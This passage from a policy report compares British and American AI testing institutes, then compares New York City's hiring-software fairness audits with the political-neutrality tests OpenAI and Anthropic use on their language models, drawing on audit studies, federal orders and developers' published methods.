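Party politics explains the change in Britain less easily than the change at NIST. A Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and Labour kept it open after winning power and later renamed it. Interest in regulating AI was weakening in several countries, which may explain the change, and both Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on responsible AI. The British government may also have wanted to please the Trump administration, in which case an American political label would have influenced a British institution.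 The timing is consistent with both explanations.

UK AISI seems to have had more success in getting developers to use its findings. Transformer looked at the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, which are developers' published reports on the models' abilities and risks. Both cards credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and neither credited CAISI with any. UK AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation elsewhere in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, so an institute can be close to a head of government and still have its findings made public.

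Money could explain much of the difference. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while AP puts it at about eight times. The estimates differ mostly because AP counts only the $10 million a year that CAISI gets from Congress, while Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, for a total of $15 million. The British budgets they imply are similar, at about $80 million for AP and just under $90 million for Transformer. The $15 million figure better reflects what CAISI could spend in 2026, so UK AISI has roughly five to six times as much funding. It also has more than three times as many staff.

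Even without political interference, an institute with that much more money and staff should find more flaws. The system cards are also an incomplete record of each institute's work, because developers write them and choose which findings to credit, and CAISI may have reported some flaws privately or passed them to security agencies. Two cards are too few to establish a general pattern. The institutes work within different systems of government, and there is no third country to compare that would show how a well-funded institute would have fared under Trump or a poorly funded one in Britain.

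The British case shows that a testing body can drop "safety" from its name and remain useful to developers, but not how much of CAISI's weakness comes from politics. A better comparison would examine what each institute found in the same model, since the two have an agreement to share research and model testing. If CAISI found the same flaws as UK AISI but only the British findings appeared in the system card, the problem would lie in publication or in relations with developers. If CAISI missed the flaws, its smaller budget and staff would be a more likely explanation.

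## Fairness audits and political-neutrality tests compared

In its March 2025 partner agreement, NIST dropped "AI fairness" and asked for work on "reducing ideological bias" instead. Both phrases concern bias in AI systems, but in the United States they have opposite political associations. Fairness audits draw most of their support from civil rights groups and Democrats, while the Trump administration backs political-neutrality tests. If these associations affect adoption, the two methods should have fared differently since January 2025 in ways that cost, law and validity cannot explain.

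### How a fairness audit works

New York City's Local Law 144 has required fairness audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year and post the results on its website, broken down by sex, race and combinations of the two.

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the software advances. Suppose the software screens 200 men and 200 women and advances 100 of the men and 84 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look, so this software would pass. If the software gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above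 the median.

Missing data can change the audit's result. Suppose another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 84 / 240 = 35% and the ratio would be 0.70. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.03. The audit is therefore compatible with both a clear failure and a slight advantage for women.

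Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) made this calculation for real audits in *Auditing the Audits*. They collected 116 New York audits published up to November 2024, and 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits gave the number missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since it puts every missing applicant in one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

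About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too little data of its own. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores could not show how the software treats people. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same software, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

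Even with complete data, the impact ratio ignores qualifications. If more of the men hold a licence that the job requires, fair software will advance more men. Software that marks down well-qualified women could still score 1.00 if the women who applied were stronger on average. Sending the same CV under different names avoids this problem, but the New York law does not require it. The ratio is also noisy in small samples. With 20 applicants of each sex, 10 successful men and 8 successful women give a ratio of 0.80, and one fewer successful woman gives 0.70.

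### Whether fairness work imposes an ideology

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

The administration has a serious argument that companies facing legal trouble whenever groups have different selection rates have a reason to adjust their decisions by race or sex until the rates match, which is itself unequal treatment. Trump made this argument in an April 2025 order against "disparate impact" liability, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. Supporters also point to Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, apparently because its developers had overcorrected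 for bias. In December 2025 David Sacks called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling" and said that models should strive for the truth.

Genevieve Smith, who leads a research programme on responsible AI at Berkeley, replied to the administration in two articles. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025) describes a study in which she and her colleagues compared ChatGPT's responses to ten varieties of English. Responses to varieties other than standard American and British English showed 9% less comprehension and were 15% more condescending. In another of her studies, only 16% of AI-generated pictures of financial analysts showed women, although women make up about 44% of financial analysts in the United States.

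Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, described software that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It predicted patients' future costs and treated them as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software selected them for extra care less often than equally sick white patients. According to Smith, replacing cost as the measure removed the bias. She agrees with Sacks that Google's correction was bad, but disagrees that it discredits other corrections.

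Smith's best examples are errors by the administration's own standard of truth. The hospital software was wrong about who was ill, and the pictures were wrong about who works in finance. A selection-rate comparison can't establish that kind of error, because nobody knows what the rates would have been if the software had judged every applicant correctly. The objection that fairness work puts equal outcomes ahead of accuracy therefore has some force against New York's audits, but little against the hospital study. The administration rejected both kinds of work when it removed whole categories of words.

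National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that the April order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability for organisations that receive federal money. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also withdrew its guidance on hiring software in 2025, but discrimination laws still apply, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out.

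That same December, New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### Compliance in New York City

New York City is a good test of whether favourable politics are enough for a method to succeed. Its overwhelmingly Democratic council passed the audit law in 2021, when a Democratic administration in Washington also wanted to act against algorithmic discrimination.

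Few employers visibly complied. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for work. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it is less informative about low-paid work.

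The missing reports do not prove that employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use identical software and have different duties. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying had helped to shape this definition. Each employer decides whether the definition describes its own hiring. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that is exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

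An employer also has a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published impact ratio below 0.80 would help the plaintiffs. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in published reports, and only nine were below 0.80. Either selective publication or mostly fair software could explain this, but auditors said that much of the software, in their experience, violated the four-fifths rule.

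Some employers avoided the audit requirement by not using the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had withdrawn it too. That may have protected some applicants from biased software, but it left them with human recruiters, whose decisions employers don't have to audit.

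The city did little to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists faulty handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

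The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The agency that enforces the law has since gained a larger budget, a data analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former senior consumer protection official in the Biden administration. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

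Political hostility cannot explain the poor results of the law's first two years. A supportive federal government may even have made them worse, because publishing a bad ratio was riskier for employers when the regulator took disparate impact seriously. Employers now have less to fear from federal agencies but more from New York State's law, so they still have an incentive not to publish. A safe harbour that kept a published audit from being used in court against an employer that fixed the problem would address that incentive, but it would also deprive some applicants of evidence.

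### Federal demand for neutral models

Political-neutrality tests had almost the opposite history from fairness audits. Developers adopted them without any law requiring a particular test, while the federal government used its purchasing power to ask for neutral models.

Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on the day the Action Plan appeared. It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means developers should not build partisan judgements into its answers. If an agency cancels a contract because the model violates these principles, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing it.

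The order does not treat all ideologies alike. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the order's examples of ideological bias include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". These ideas are among the reasons people run fairness audits, so the order supports political-neutrality tests while labelling some of the reasoning behind fairness audits as political.

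In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had to put the two principles into contracts for language models and ask suppliers for basic documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. They could also ask how a supplier had tested for bias. But the guidance did not prescribe a test or a passing score, so two agencies could judge the same model differently.

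The General Services Administration went further in its 2026 draft contract clause. According to FedScoop, the clause would let the government test suppliers' models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors. The draft lists bias separately from ideological content, so officials could in principle use it to run a fairness test. The agency did not answer FedScoop's questions about what the tests would contain or whether it would publish the results. Because the clause is a draft, it does not bind suppliers and is weaker evidence of adoption than the December guidance.

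### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for neutrality

OpenAI published its test in October 2025 under the title *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. Its researchers wrote five questions on each of about 100 political and cultural topics, with wording that ranged from strongly conservative through neutral to strongly liberal. A question about immigration might be a calm request for the arguments on both sides or an angry accusation that one side is betraying the country.

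Another OpenAI model then graded each answer from 0 (neutral) to 1 (biased), looking for five faults:

- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a disputed question more fully than the other
- inflaming the user's political feelings
- dismissing the user's view
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its models stayed close to neutral on calm questions and showed moderate bias on emotional ones, and that strongly liberal wording affected them more than strongly conservative wording. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The company also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. The rate among answers to political questions could be much higher, because most people use ChatGPT for other things. If 1% of answers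 were political, for example, nearly 1% of those could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published the next month, compares answers to mirrored requests. For example, a tester asks the model to argue that the Democrats' healthcare policies are better, then to argue that the Republicans' are. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks include essays, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the model had helped both sides equally well. It also recorded whether each answer mentioned opposing views and whether the model refused.

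| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The models rank differently depending on the measure. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Grok 4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the scores illustrate the method but don't describe current models.

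A developer that grades with its own model might favour itself, although Anthropic's models did not come first. Anthropic repeated part of the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5, whose verdicts on even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, compared with about 85% agreement between human raters. Agreement between models makes the scores more repeatable, but two models trained on similar text could share a political slant and miss the same faults.

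Brookings criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for revealing too little about how they developed their political-neutrality tests and whether outsiders had checked them. The criticism applies more to OpenAI, which described its 500 questions without publishing the full set. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a sceptic can run the test with a different grader.

### Whether neutrality tests measure neutrality

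Earlier researchers mostly gave models political questionnaires written for people. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, showed that the results were unstable. Models expressed different opinions when they had to choose from a list of answers than when they could reply freely, and rewording a question could change the answer. Those models are now obsolete, but the objection to the method remains, since few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire.

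Brookings had similar problems when it gave two questionnaires to seven chatbots in 2025. The researchers asked each question three times, in separate conversations, and pressed a chatbot up to five times if it would not choose an answer. Most mainstream chatbots scored left of centre, much as they had in 2024. Grok had moved to the right on one questionnaire, but the other classified it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, which the social media company Gab built to be conservative, was the most right-wing of the seven but gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions. Truth Social's chatbot cited conservative sources and still scored as left-leaning. Gemini almost always refused to answer, and a questionnaire provides no way to tell refusal from neutrality.

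Asking users avoids some of these problems. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw most of the models as leaning left. They saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. So conservative complaints about chatbots had a factual basis, at least for the models of that time. But an accurate answer may look slanted if the evidence favours one party's position.

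Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no test can settle what neutrality is. A moderate position is still political, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They therefore propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a drawback. A model that refuses political questions treats both sides alike but is not very useful. One that presents every reasonable view is more useful, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and giving a weak claim equal space can mislead the reader. A model can also label its own bias, or give every user the same answer whatever their politics.

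These choices explain why the two companies' tests can give different results. OpenAI mainly checks whether an answer stays objective when the user does not, whereas Anthropic checks whether the model is equally helpful to both sides. A model that wrote two equally one-sided essays on request would do well on Anthropic's main measure but could do badly on a test of balanced coverage. The federal order's principles can conflict in a similar way, because a truthful model will sometimes have to tell one side that it is wrong, for example about climate change. An official who wanted to reject a particular supplier could emphasise whichever principle its model had broken.

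### Explaining the difference in uptake

| | Fairness audit under New York City's law | Developers' political-neutrality test |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Employer | Developer |
| Information needed | Applicants' race and sex | Prompts and the model's answers |
| Who runs it | Independent auditor | Developer |
| Main risk of a bad result | Discrimination lawsuit | Bad publicity or a lost federal contract |
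| Federal policy since 2025 | Less enforcement against unequal effects | Neutrality as a condition of purchase |

Political labels best explain why the federal government dropped one kind of bias work and took up another within months. In its documents, it described the first kind in partisan terms. Validity does not explain the switch, because questionnaires were the best-known measure of political slant at the time and researchers had already shown their faults. Cost does not explain it either, since NIST could have left "AI fairness" in a document at no expense.

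For developers, the effect of political labels is hard to separate from the effects of purchasing rules and public reputation, because the administration wrote the rules to act on a label. OpenAI published its test less than three months after the order. Anthropic published its own the month after Sacks's "woke AI" charge drew a public reply from Dario Amodei. But Meta had already said in April 2025, before the order, that it was trying to reduce left-leaning bias in its Llama models. Developers also have a commercial motive, since the ChatGPT experiment found that people who think a chatbot favours the other party are less willing to be persuaded by it.

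Cost and legal risk account for most of the difference between New York's employers and the developers. Anthropic's test needs 2,700 answers and a few thousand automated grades, but no personal data. An employer has to collect sensitive information, pay an outside auditor and publish a result that may be used in court. These obstacles would have remained even if fairness audits had unanimous political support. About half of the local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 did favour audits of hiring software.

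A better comparison is between tests that the same developers can run at roughly the same cost. BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, costs about as little to run as a neutrality test. Desai and colleagues found that companies were still reporting BBQ results for new models in 2026, after the July 2025 order, which suggests that a "woke" label is not enough to make developers abandon a fairness test. The study did not count reports before and after the order, so reporting may have partly declined. Companies may also have kept reporting BBQ partly out of habit and because capable models score well on it.

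Comparing fairness audits with political-neutrality tests cannot show how much a political label affects adoption, because the two methods measure different things. A chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties and still rank women's CVs below men's, while hiring software can select every group at the same rate without ever producing a political opinion. In the adoption model, the remaining gap could be attributed to the label (L) only if effectiveness (E) were the same for both methods, and no common scale exists for comparing it. The two methods also reached different adopters through different laws.

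Fairness audits and political-neutrality tests differ less in procedure than in politics, so researchers could measure how the label affects adoption. They could offer companies one paired test that covers both demographic groups and political views, describe it to half of them as a fairness audit and to the other half as a neutrality test, and record how many companies in each half run it and publish the results.
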